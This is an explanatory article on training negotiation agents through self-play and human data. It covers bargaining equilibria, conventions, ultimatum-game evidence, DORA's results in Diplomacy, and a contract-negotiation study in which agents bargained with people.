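# Training negotiation agents whose offers people accept: self-play, human data and what can be guaranteed

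## What is asked of an agent that negotiates with people?

A negotiation agent is a program that makes, answers and accepts offers for a person or an organization. Companies already use them. In 2022, Walmart adopted one from the firm Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts too numerous for people to handle one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025).

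Researchers mainly train negotiation agents by having them practise against copies of themselves, imitate people in recorded negotiations, or both. However it is trained, the agent needs the other person to say yes. A seller's agent earns nothing if the buyer walks away, whereas a chess program can win without its opponent's agreement.

### A car sale as a game

Business schools teach bargaining with a role-play about a used car. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (Shea and Yu, 2024) reproduces the instructions for both roles. The car is a 2004 Honda Accord with 50,000 miles, and similar cars sell for $11,000 to $15,000. The seller wants to get rid of it within two hours, and a dealer has offered $12,500 for it as a trade-in. The buyer has a check for $13,500, needs a car that day, and could spend that money on a Ford Taurus instead, which is much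 less appealing. Neither side sees the other's instructions.

Each side's fallback option sets its reservation price, the worst price it can accept, which here is $12,500 for the seller and $13,500 for the buyer. The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates, here the $1,000 between the two prices. At a price p, the seller gains p − 12,500 and the buyer gains 13,500 − p, so the two gains always add to 1,000. If the talks fail, each side receives its disagreement payoff, which is zero when gains are measured relative to the fallback options. Shea and Yu set this payoff at $100 in their own model. They cite experiments in which disagreements were common, and infer that many people would rather leave than sign a deal that gives them almost nothing.

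In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The car sale is a general-sum game, in which the players can gain or lose together. Between $12,500 and $13,500, each extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer, but if the negotiation fails, the two lose $1,000 between them.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a seller's policy might be to accept an offer of $12,700 one time in five and otherwise ask for $13,000. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed set of opponents, so what counts as good bargaining depends on the opponent. If a buyer will agree to any price up to $13,500, the seller's best response is to demand $13,500, but if the buyer will walk out at any price over $13,000, it is to ask for $13,000.

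A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a simplified negotiation, a seller and a buyer each write down how much of a $1,000 surplus they demand, and the deal goes through only if the demands total $1,000 or less. If the seller writes $900 and the buyer $100, neither can do better alone, because demanding more would prevent the deal and demanding less would bring in less money. The same holds for $500 and $500, or for $100 and $900. Shea and Yu prove this for every division of the full surplus, so equilibrium alone does not determine the price.

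### Learning by self-play and by imitation

In self-play, an agent trains by bargaining with copies of itself many thousands of times. After each round, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher payoffs more probable. As the agent improves, so does its opponent. The method needs no human records, and it comes with a guarantee in two-player zero-sum games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee does not extend to games that involve cooperation.

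Developers train an imitation policy on records of human negotiations, a procedure also called behavioral cloning. They break each record into situations and the actions people took in them, then adjust the policy to make those actions as probable as possible. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained one on 5,808 dialogues between online workers. Imitation training doesn't reward good outcomes, so a foolish concession in the data counts as much as a shrewd one.

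### Three testbeds

The used-car exercise has one issue, the price. The surplus is fixed, so the parties decide only how to split it and whether to make a deal. The exercise is useful because an experimenter can calculate each side's gain to the dollar and compare an agent's results with people's. Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, a paper on a negotiation coach built from a language model, recorded MBA students bargaining over a Honda Accord in a version of the exercise. The students reached a deal in 13 of 14 conversations (93%), at an average price of about $12,900.

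Deal or No Deal, the game that Lewis and colleagues built, adds the possibility of trades. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pile. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both. The players chat in free text until one declares an agreement. Each then enters the agreed division separately, and both score zero if the entries conflict. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

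In one game that Lewis and colleagues report, a person and an agent divided a book, a hat and three balls. The person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. The agent got the book and the hat, for 10 points, and the person got the balls, for 6. The reverse division would have been worse for both, with 0 points for the agent and 4 for the person. A deal is Pareto optimal if neither side's score can rise without the other's falling. This measure isn't useful for the car sale, because any price between the two reservation prices is Pareto optimal. In Deal or No Deal, 76.9% of people's agreements were. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, model the same game as alternating proposals, which separates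 the choice of an offer from its wording.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain supply centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. An army or fleet may hold its position, move or support another unit, and a fleet may also convoy an army across water. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so the number of combinations is enormous. Many games end in a draw, and Bakhtin and colleagues then score players by the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would receive about 66%, 23% and 11%.

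Players can cooperate because a unit may support the units of another power. A lone attack on a defended province usually fails, but it can succeed with a neighbor's support. The seven scores always add up to the same total, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but two players can still both gain at the expense of the other five. They arrange this by talking in the ordinary game, while in no-press Diplomacy they send no messages and form alliances only through moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the signals that players have developed: they use a support order to propose an alliance, a convoy order to Switzerland to propose a draw, and, under some rules, even an impossible order to hint at whom to attack.

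No-press Diplomacy is useful to researchers because it has a large archive of human games (Paquette and colleagues collected 33,279) and players willing to enter tournaments against machines. It tests tacit cooperation, meaning whether an agent can read other people's intentions and make moves that they can understand. But players never make offers, name prices, or accept or refuse a deal. Success in the game is therefore evidence of bargaining skill only if we assume that fitting in with people's habits on a map takes the same kind of skill as fitting in with them over a price.

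### What counts as acceptance

In the simplest sense, people accept an offer when they agree to the deal, so acceptance is measured by the share of negotiations that end in one. That share means little without a human figure for the same scenario, because people's own rates vary widely between scenarios. The MBA students who reached a deal in 93% of their negotiations over the Honda did so in 31% over a second car and 100% over a third.

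Measured acceptance also depends on how the experimenter treats people who leave. In a test with 30 people, Shea and Yu removed conversations in which a participant walked away from a price that would have left them better off, because they considered this irrational or a misunderstanding of the instructions. Lewis and colleagues saw the same behavior and interpreted it as a preference, since their participants often chose zero points over giving in to a stubborn opponent. The second reading is safer for anyone building an agent, because the sale is lost whether a buyer leaves out of annoyance or for a better price. A test that excludes such refusals therefore cannot measure whether people will accept an agent's offers.

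The next measure is the payoff to each side, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose three sellers with different policies each meet the same ten buyers for the Honda. Four of the buyers will pay at most $13,000, and the other six will pay up to $13,400.

| Seller's policy | Deals | Seller's gain per deal | Seller's average gain over all ten | Buyers' average gain over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
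| Always concedes to $12,500 | 10 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Holds at $13,000 | 10 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Holds at $13,400 | 6 | $900 | $540 | $60 |

The seller who always concedes closes every deal but earns exactly what the dealer would have paid. The seller who holds at $13,400 earns the most, and holding at that price is the best response to this set of buyers, but it loses four deals in ten and destroys $400 of surplus per negotiation. Ranking the sellers by deal rate alone leaves the first two tied, while ranking them by their own payoff puts the third ahead.

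Real agents show the same split, and which one negotiates better depends on the measure. When Lewis and colleagues tested their agents on people, the imitation policy reached agreement in 76.5% of dialogues and scored 6.2 points per agreement. A version trained and equipped to seek reward scored 8.0 per agreement but agreed only 57.2% of the time. If failures count as zero, the imitation policy averaged 4.7 points and the reward-seeking agent 4.6. The reward-seeking agent's deals were Pareto optimal more often, at 82.4% against 66.2%.

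One of the two sellers in Shea and Yu's test, OpenAI's language model GPT-4, is a real example of the conceding seller. It was told not to go below $12,500. Its average price was $12,702, which left it about a fifth of the surplus, and in one conversation it dropped from $13,000 to $12,500 in two steps. Participants still rated it 3.97 out of 5 both as a negotiator and for human-likeness, though some complained in their comments that it gave in too easily.

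Ratings of this kind, collected after the negotiation, are a third way to measure acceptance. The standard questionnaire is the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu developed in *What do People Value when they Negotiate?*. They asked students, community members and practitioners what they cared about in a negotiation, sorted the answers into 20 categories, and arrived at four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. Other researchers ask shorter questions. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), among the 319 participants who reached an agreement, those in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with it 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those in the control group. Only people who reach a deal can rate their satisfaction with it, so an agent that drives dissatisfied people away may get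 higher ratings as a result.

The evidence is mixed on whether being pleasant costs a negotiator money. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals and got better ratings from their counterparts, but they claimed less of the value in the deals they made. According to MIT Sloan, many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win, but cold agents tended to do worse. The raters were also language models, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.54, which is high enough to be informative but too low to replace a human panel. *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2019) examined the conflict between being liked and winning in an earlier contest, where agents negotiated repeatedly with people,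 and found that agents could do both.

A person may also accept a deal but avoid the same partner later, so some studies ask about willingness to deal again. In *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people negotiated in two rounds. Their feelings after the first round predicted whether they wanted to face the same counterpart again, but their earnings did not. Those who felt better also earned more in the second round, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. Both sides in that study were human, and *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether human negotiators react to a machine in the same way.

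People may also be willing to cooperate with an agent because they think they can exploit it. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts which of four agents they would most like to cooperate with. One expert chose an agent partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable, and added that this was "potentially exploitable".

The last common measure needs no human participants. Researchers hold back some recorded games and count how often the policy's most probable action is the one the person took. The imitation policy of Paquette and colleagues predicted 61.3% of individual orders in Diplomacy when it could see the player's true earlier orders for that turn, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders. This measures resemblance to people, so an agent with a perfect score would also make their mistakes. In the MBA students' car negotiations, for example, Shea and colleagues judged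 34 of the buyers' 73 counteroffers to be weak.

The term "human-compatible" makes it easy to confuse acting like people with succeeding with them. Shea and Yu use it as a synonym for "human-like", covering any action a person would also take in the same situation. Their example of a failure is an agent that haggles to the cent over a car worth thousands. An agent's owner would find a narrower definition more useful, under which a policy is human-compatible if it earns well with people because it fits what they do and expect. The students' weak counteroffers meet only Shea and Yu's definition, while the round-number offer meets both.

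## Why does self-play come with a guarantee in chess but not in bargaining?

### The minimax guarantee

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. The first player has a policy that earns at least this value on average against any opponent, and the second player has a policy that concedes no more than this value on average. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage, the value is zero, so a player who follows an equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Chess is balanced if the players alternate between White and Black.

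In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to play each action a third of the time. Against any opponent, even one who knows the policy, it wins, draws and loses equally often. It therefore only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every round. The policy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but not that they'll win as much as they could.

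Zero-sum games have a second property that matters when an agent leaves training and meets a stranger. Suppose that two separate training runs end in two different equilibria, (A, B) and (A′, B′), and write u for the first player's average gain. Then

u(A, B) ≤ u(A, B′) ≤ u(A′, B′) ≤ u(A′, B) ≤ u(A, B).

The first inequality holds because B is the second player's best response to A, so a switch to B′ cannot hurt the first player. The second holds because A′ is the first player's best response to B′. The other two follow in the same way. The chain starts and ends with the same value, so all the values in it are equal. A player from one run therefore loses nothing by facing a player from the other.

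### From regret to equilibrium

Self-play algorithms with a proven guarantee work by keeping regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses regret matching. For each action, this algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the policy in use. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals.

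In rock-paper-scissors, a player starts with equal probabilities, which earn 0 on average. If the opponent shows paper, rock would have earned −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, so the player switches to scissors. If the opponent then shows rock, scissors loses, and rock would have done better by 1 and paper by 2. Adding these to the first-round figures gives totals of 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, so in the third round the player chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. If both players learn this way, their policies may keep changing from round to round, but their average policies over all rounds approach the equilibrium.

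Suppose the first player's average gain over the training run is g, and each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed action would have earned the first player more than g + ε against the second player's average policy. Because the game is zero-sum, the second player's average gain is −g, so no fixed action by the second player would have held the first player's average policy below g − ε. If both players use their average policies, then, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating. With regret matching, reducing average regret to ε takes at worst on the order of 1/ε² rounds, so halving it may take four times as many.

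The proof works only if the two gains cancel. In a general-sum game they don't, and low regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would earn more on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others went on as before. The players' actions may depend on each other through their shared history of training, which is why the equilibrium is called "correlated".

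In the demand game from the previous section, a seller and a buyer each claim part of a $1,000 surplus. Suppose that in half the training rounds the seller demands $900 and the buyer $100, and in the other half the reverse. Each earns $500 on average. A seller who always demanded $900 would get it only half the time, for an average of $450, and any other fixed demand would earn less. The same is true for the buyer, so neither player has any regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

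If each player instead follows its own average policy independently, it demands $900 half the time and $100 half the time. A quarter of the negotiations fail because both demand $900, and in another quarter both demand $100 and leave $800 unclaimed. Each player's average gain falls from $500 to $275. These independent policies aren't an equilibrium, since either player could raise its average to $450 by always demanding $900.

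Algorithms often do better in practice than the theory guarantees. In a 2022 paper on Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues used a related algorithm called hedge, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its average payoff. They report that it often comes close to a Nash equilibrium outside zero-sum games too. Regret matching has also produced strong play in six-player poker. In bargaining, however, even an exact Nash equilibrium would not guarantee that people accept the agent's offers.

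### A thousand ways to split $1,000

Every exact split of the $1,000 is a Nash equilibrium, for the same reason that $900 and $100 is. If the seller demands x dollars and the buyer demands the remaining 1,000 − x, either side gets less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. In whole dollars, there are 1,001 such equilibria, from everything for the buyer to everything for the seller.

The argument applies only to splits that give each player at least the disagreement payoff. If walking away is worth $100 to each side, as in Shea and Yu's model, a player with a $60 share would rather have no deal. The argument therefore covers only the 801 splits that give each side between $100 and $900.

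Mutual refusal can also be an equilibrium. If both sides demand the full $1,000, the seller can get a deal only by demanding zero, which earns no more than failure does. The buyer is in the same position, so neither side can gain by changing its demand alone, and the whole surplus is lost. If each side has a disagreement payoff of $100, less extreme demands can also produce an equilibrium without a deal. For example, when both negotiators demand $950, neither gains by lowering its demand, because the most it could get from a deal is $50.

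In bargaining, unlike in a zero-sum game, a seller's policy from one equilibrium and a buyer's policy from another may not form an equilibrium together. Suppose one training run ends with $600 for the seller and $400 for the buyer, and another ends with the reverse. A seller from the first run and a buyer from the second each demand $600, so the sale fails. A seller from the second run and a buyer from the first each demand $400, leaving $200 unclaimed. Both problems arise even though each of the four policies is part of an equilibrium and so did as well as possible against its own training partner.

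Training gives no reason to expect that the two copies will reach the equilibrium people use. Suppose they take turns switching to the best response. If the buyer starts by demanding $300, the seller's best response is to demand $700. The buyer's best response to that is $300 again, so learning stops. If the buyer had started at $650, the seller would have ended with $350. The result depends on an arbitrary starting point, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

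A form of von Neumann's guarantee still holds in bargaining, because a player in any finite game can find the policy with the best worst case. But in the demand game, the worst case is a partner who demands everything, and no policy earns more than zero against that partner. The seller of the Honda is guaranteed only the $12,500 that the dealer would have paid anyway.

### Conventions

When there are several workable ways to coordinate, game theorists call each one a convention. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines two conventions as incompatible if a player from one and partners from the other don't form an equilibrium. The $600 seller and the $600 buyer come from incompatible conventions.

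The researchers tested the idea with simulated traffic. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. The researchers repeated the training 20 times, and the agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards when moved into a group that drove on the other side.

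Language allows many more conventions than traffic does. In a second game, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks was the goal, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. All of them work equally well, and agents that trained separately couldn't communicate. By the same reasoning, Bakhtin and colleagues expect that an agent trained to talk purely by self-play would almost certainly not learn English.

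Self-play can also settle on a convention that is worse for everyone. The third test was a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players can each collect a plant alone for 1 point or earn 5 points each by reaching a stag together. Early in training, each agent's partner is too unskilled for joint hunting to be worthwhile, so both agents learn to collect plants. Agents trained with ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run.

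Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed this problem by showing the agent a few actions from the group it would join, and rewarding it during training for giving those actions a high probability. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each driver, were enough for the agent to learn to drive on the side of the road the group used. Agents trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove poorly. In the Stag Hunt, agents that saw a moderate number of a hunting partner's actions often learned to hunt, and earned more than pairs trained together by ordinary self-play.

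The method works because the agent only has to learn from the data which of two known solutions applies, not how to drive. In the demand game, a single observation could be enough. If training starts from a buyer who demands $500, the seller's best response is $500, and the process ends there. But the method assumes that the partners already play some equilibrium, and the partners in these tests were programs with no conflict over which convention to use. The seller of a car prefers a convention that favors sellers, and Lerer and Peysakhovich leave such partly opposed interests to future work.

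### What people do with a low offer

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of a final offer. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The standard analysis works backward from the last move. A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing and accepts. The proposer foresees this and offers $1 out of $1,000. In the Honda negotiation, the equivalent offer would be a seller's final price of $13,499.

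The game has other Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder rejects everything under $400 and the proposer offers $400, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Textbooks exclude this equilibrium by requiring every action to be a best response even in situations that never arise, a condition called subgame perfection. If a $1 offer did arrive, rejecting it would cost the responder a dollar, so the threat to reject low offers isn't credible.

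People don't behave this way. The first experiment, described in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982), used sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the results. The average offer was 37% of the money, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When the participants returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

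Later studies found much the same. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of the ultimatum game and a related game, found that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

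*Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade from 2,000 Classroom Experiments* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) has the largest dataset, with 6,505 pairs who played on an online platform for classroom experiments, most of them without real money. The average offer was 36.8 points out of 100, and responders accepted 64% of offers. The acceptance rate jumped by about 20 percentage points at an equal split, from roughly 74% just below half to 94%.

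These rates give the proposer's expected income, which is the amount the proposer keeps if the responder accepts, multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The table scales everything to $1,000.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Acceptance rate | Expected income | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $800 | under 50% | under $400 | *Social preferences across different populations* |
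| $404 | $596 | 84% | about $500 | Oosterbeek and colleagues (averages) |
| $490 | $510 | about 74% | about $377 | Lin and colleagues |
| $500 | $500 | 94% | $470 | Lin and colleagues |

The rows come from different groups of people, so small differences between them mean little, and the $404 row doesn't show that 40% is better than half. The comparison within the classroom data is more reliable. A proposer there who kept an extra $10 lost about $93 in expected income. The low offer also does badly. Since an equal split is worth $470, offering $200 would pay better only if at least 59% of responders accepted, and offering $1 only if about 47% did.

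Averages alone are not a reliable basis for estimating how people respond to low offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the rejection rate fell by about half a percentage point for each extra percentage point offered. Extending that trend down to a $200 offer would predict acceptance of about 74% and an expected income of $590, which would make a low offer look profitable. But the trend comes from comparing whole experiments, whose average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, and the researchers call averages a crude summary of such data.

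Another doubt about the classroom figures is whether they hold when people are paid. In the 108 observations that Lin and colleagues could link to real money, the average offer was 47.2 points and responders accepted 91.7% of offers. That sample is too small to show whether acceptance also jumps at exactly half when people are paid. Larger sums make people more willing to accept. In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, raising the sum by 48% reduced rejections as much as raising the offered share by one percentage point did.

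*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) pooled seven studies of repeated play with changing partners and found that, with experience, responders rejected low offers more often and accepted high ones more often. This suggests that people don't reject low offers simply because they misunderstand the game. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer if the one before it had been larger. Models in which people reciprocate kind and unkind treatment fitted the data better than models in which they gradually learn which responses earn them more.

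Learning algorithms also don't have to reach the textbook equilibrium. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson made this point in *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995), which studies learning with random errors in the ultimatum game. If a responder rejects $1 out of $1,000, the responder loses $1 and the proposer loses $999. Proposers therefore have a strong incentive to stop making low offers, while responders have only a weak incentive to stop rejecting them. Once low offers become rare, a habit of rejecting them costs almost nothing. If responders are also more prone to error than proposers, learning can settle on an equilibrium in which the responder gets a substantial share.

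A self-play agent may therefore turn out stingy or generous, depending on its starting point and how much each side experiments during training. A generous result is not evidence that the agent has learned what people want, since another run with different settings could produce a different result.

### A wrong reward or a wrong equilibrium

An agent can fail with people for two reasons. People may value something other than money, in which case the training used the wrong payoffs. Or the payoffs may be right, but people follow a different convention from the one the agent learned.

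In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for the first case. In one part of it, a person's satisfaction with a deal equals their own gain minus α times how much more the other side gains. A responder who gets $200 while the proposer keeps $800 is behind by $600. With α = 0.5, accepting is worth 200 − 0.5 × 600 = −100, which is worse than the zero from rejecting. This responder accepts only offers of at least $250, and rejecting anything less is a best response.

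In self-play, the copy that answers an offer normally has the same reward function as the copy that makes it. If the reward is money, the answering copy has no reason to reject $1, and the proposing copy can learn to rely on this. The error is in the simulated responder's payoffs, so the remedy is to make those payoffs like people's or to replace the responder with a model of how people respond. The agent's owner may still want only money, since at the acceptance rates in the table, a proposer would earn more on average by offering half than by offering $200.

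Changing the payoffs doesn't help if the agent has learned a different convention from the people it bargains with. Suppose buyers care only about money and expect to split the surplus evenly, while a seller's agent has learned in self-play to demand $700 of every $1,000. The agent's reward is correct and its policy is part of an equilibrium, but its $700 and the buyer's $500 add up to more than the surplus. The agent needs evidence of what these buyers do, just as a self-driving car needs data on which side of the road people use.

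The ultimatum game helps to tell the two causes apart. The responder moves last and has nothing left to coordinate, so someone who cared only about money would have no reason to reject $200. Rejections therefore suggest that people's payoffs include more than money. But people's idea of a fair offer may be partly a convention. The classroom responders treated 50 points very differently from 49, and a formula that subtracts a little for each dollar of inequality has no such jump. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders rejected more often in Asia than in the eastern United States, and less often in the western United States than in the eastern, although offers didn't differ significantly between regions. A fairness term that fits one group may therefore be wrong for another.

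The rules of Diplomacy fix the score, so DORA, the self-play agent of Bakhtin and colleagues, probably did poorly among agents built from human games mainly because their conventions differed from its own. In the sale of a car, the agent's model of the payoffs may also be wrong, and correcting it would still not determine which convention people follow. If the buyer and the seller both had Fehr and Schmidt's preferences with α = 0.5, every split that gave each of them at least $250 would remain an equilibrium of the demand game, which makes 501 possible splits in whole dollars.

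## How do agents trained only by self-play fare with people?

Bakhtin and colleagues trained their agent DORA without any human games on two versions of no-press Diplomacy. The first has two players, France and Austria, so it is zero-sum and the minimax guarantee applies. The second is the full seven-player game, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Comparing the two shows how self-play does with and without the guarantee.

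### How DORA learns

DORA has two neural networks. The value network looks at a board position and estimates the score each player will end with. The proposal network suggests orders worth considering, because a player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations. On each turn of a training game, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws 250 sets of orders per player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most probable.
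2. It uses the value network to score the positions that combinations of these orders would lead to.
3. It runs 256 rounds of regret matching on the scores, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium for the turn.
4. It draws each player's orders from this equilibrium, but about one time in ten it picks a candidate at random in order to explore.
5. It trains the value network to predict the players' average scores under the equilibrium, and the proposal network to reproduce the equilibrium's probabilities.

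A small example, with payoffs from Bakhtin and colleagues, illustrates the third step. An attacker goes north or south, and a defender chooses which side to protect. The numbers are the attacker's gains, which equal the defender's losses.

| | Defender protects north | Defender protects south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | −1 | 2 |
| Attack south | 1 | −3 |

In equilibrium, the attacker goes north with probability 4/7 and the defender protects the north with probability 5/7. The attacker then loses 1/7 of a point on average. The proposal network would learn these probabilities, and the value network would learn that the position is worth −1/7 to the attacker. Apart from a discount for later turns, the update for a position s before the end of the game is

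V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α Σ σ(a) V(sₐ).

Here σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of the combination of orders a, sₐ is the position that a leads to, and α is the learning rate. Each position's value depends on the values of the positions that follow it, so information about wins and losses spreads backward from the end of the game.

The 50 candidates may not include the best move. In one game against a person, DORA, playing France, had an army deep in Austrian territory. Only two of Austria's more than four million possible actions would both dislodge the army and cut off its retreat east. Neither was among DORA's candidates, but human players found them quickly. The researchers therefore added a search for overlooked moves. The program takes a good set of orders, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and tests up to 1,000 such variants at a time. If the best variant does clearly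 better against the current equilibrium, the program adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium.

### Two players: strong but exploitable

DORA played 26 games against five leading players of two-player Diplomacy, including the top-ranked one on webdiplomacy.net. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, the harder side, for an average of 87%.

The researchers also corrected for luck in DORA's own random choices. Suppose the attacker in the table goes north 60% of the time and the defender protects the south. The attacker's expected gain is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. If the attacker went north, it gained 2 points by luck, and the correction subtracts them. After this correction, DORA's average was 78%, still far above that of its opponents.

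An equilibrium policy would also score at least 50% on average against any opponent, provided that the players alternate between the two powers. To test whether DORA met this standard, the researchers kept it fixed and trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The opponent won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for overlooked moves during play. DORA was therefore far from an equilibrium, even though self-play should in theory reach one in this kind of game.

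The proof of convergence covers a simpler algorithm, which stores a separate value for every position, considers every legal action and visits every position infinitely often. DORA uses neural networks and sampling instead. Bakhtin and colleagues aren't surprised that DORA can be exploited, since one superhuman Go program can beat another nearly every time. The human players could practice against DORA as much as they liked, but none ended with a winning record. Its weaknesses were therefore hard for people to find, though an opponent with enough computing power could find them.

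### Seven players: one against six

In the full game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each scores 14.3% on average. Two of the agents, DipNet and SearchBot, were built using data from human games. DipNet is the imitation policy of Paquette and colleagues, and SearchBot improves on an imitation policy by searching for an equilibrium on each turn.

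| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA did well among the weaker imitation policies, so skill can partly make up for unfamiliar habits. It scored below par among SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot among DORAs did much worse, which suggests that the two follow different conventions. In Diplomacy, a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Two allies will fail if each expects the other to attack, or if they have different provinces in mind.

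The results against SearchBot could have other explanations, because the two agents differ in their training data and networks as well as in their habits. The two runs of DORA used the same method and differed in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the random choices in training. If one run had simply produced a weaker player, the other should have scored above 14.3% against six copies of it, but both scored far below that. This result is the strongest evidence for incompatible conventions, because a difference in skill can't explain it.

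This evidence comes from only two runs. The researchers measured exploitability only in the two-player game, so neither run is known to have reached an equilibrium with seven players. The opponents here were programs, and DORA played against people in the seven-player game only later, in a tournament.

### Outscoring people in a contract negotiation

A test of actual bargaining with people had a more favorable result. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each party has private values for the clauses, with the positive values adding up to 12 points and the negative ones to −12. An offer marks each clause as included or excluded, and a party accepts by repeating the offer it just received. The talks fail after 30 offers without agreement.

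The agents learned by negotiating with each other, without human data. A selfish agent's reward was its own points. A prosocial agent received its points only if the deal was Pareto optimal and gave both sides a positive score, and otherwise lost half a point on the researchers' scale. Both kinds were penalized for failing to agree. The researchers trained each kind against selfish and prosocial partners, which gave four agents, and added a fifth that learned to switch among them.

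Thirty-eight colleagues of the researchers then each played three games against every agent, for 114 games per agent. The table gives scores as a fraction of the 12-point maximum.

| Agent | Games with a deal | Agent's score | Person's score | Agent ahead, share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, trained with selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 61% |
| Selfish, trained with prosocial | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68% |
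| Prosocial, trained with prosocial | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 37% |
| Prosocial, trained with selfish | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 40% |
| Switching | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 47% |

Sunder and colleagues conclude that the selfish agents outscored people most of the time. But their figures evidently leave out games that ended without a deal, since the shares of wins, losses and ties add up to 100% even though more than a quarter of the selfish agents' games ended that way. Across all games, the two selfish agents outscored people about 45% and 50% of the time.

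Outscoring someone is also a poor measure of acceptance. A seller who takes $900 of a $1,000 surplus in two negotiations but drives away the buyer in eight others has outscored the buyer in every deal. Agreement rates are a better measure, and people refused the selfish agents two to four times as often as the prosocial ones. The selfish agents scored at most 0.04 higher than the prosocial agents, while people scored 0.13 to 0.23 lower with them than with the prosocial agents. If these averages leave out failed negotiations, the selfish agents earned less overall than the prosocial ones.

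The incentives may have made refusals more common. Participants got a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so someone about to finish behind lost no reward by refusing. The study also included no games between two people, which would have shown how often deals fail without an agent.

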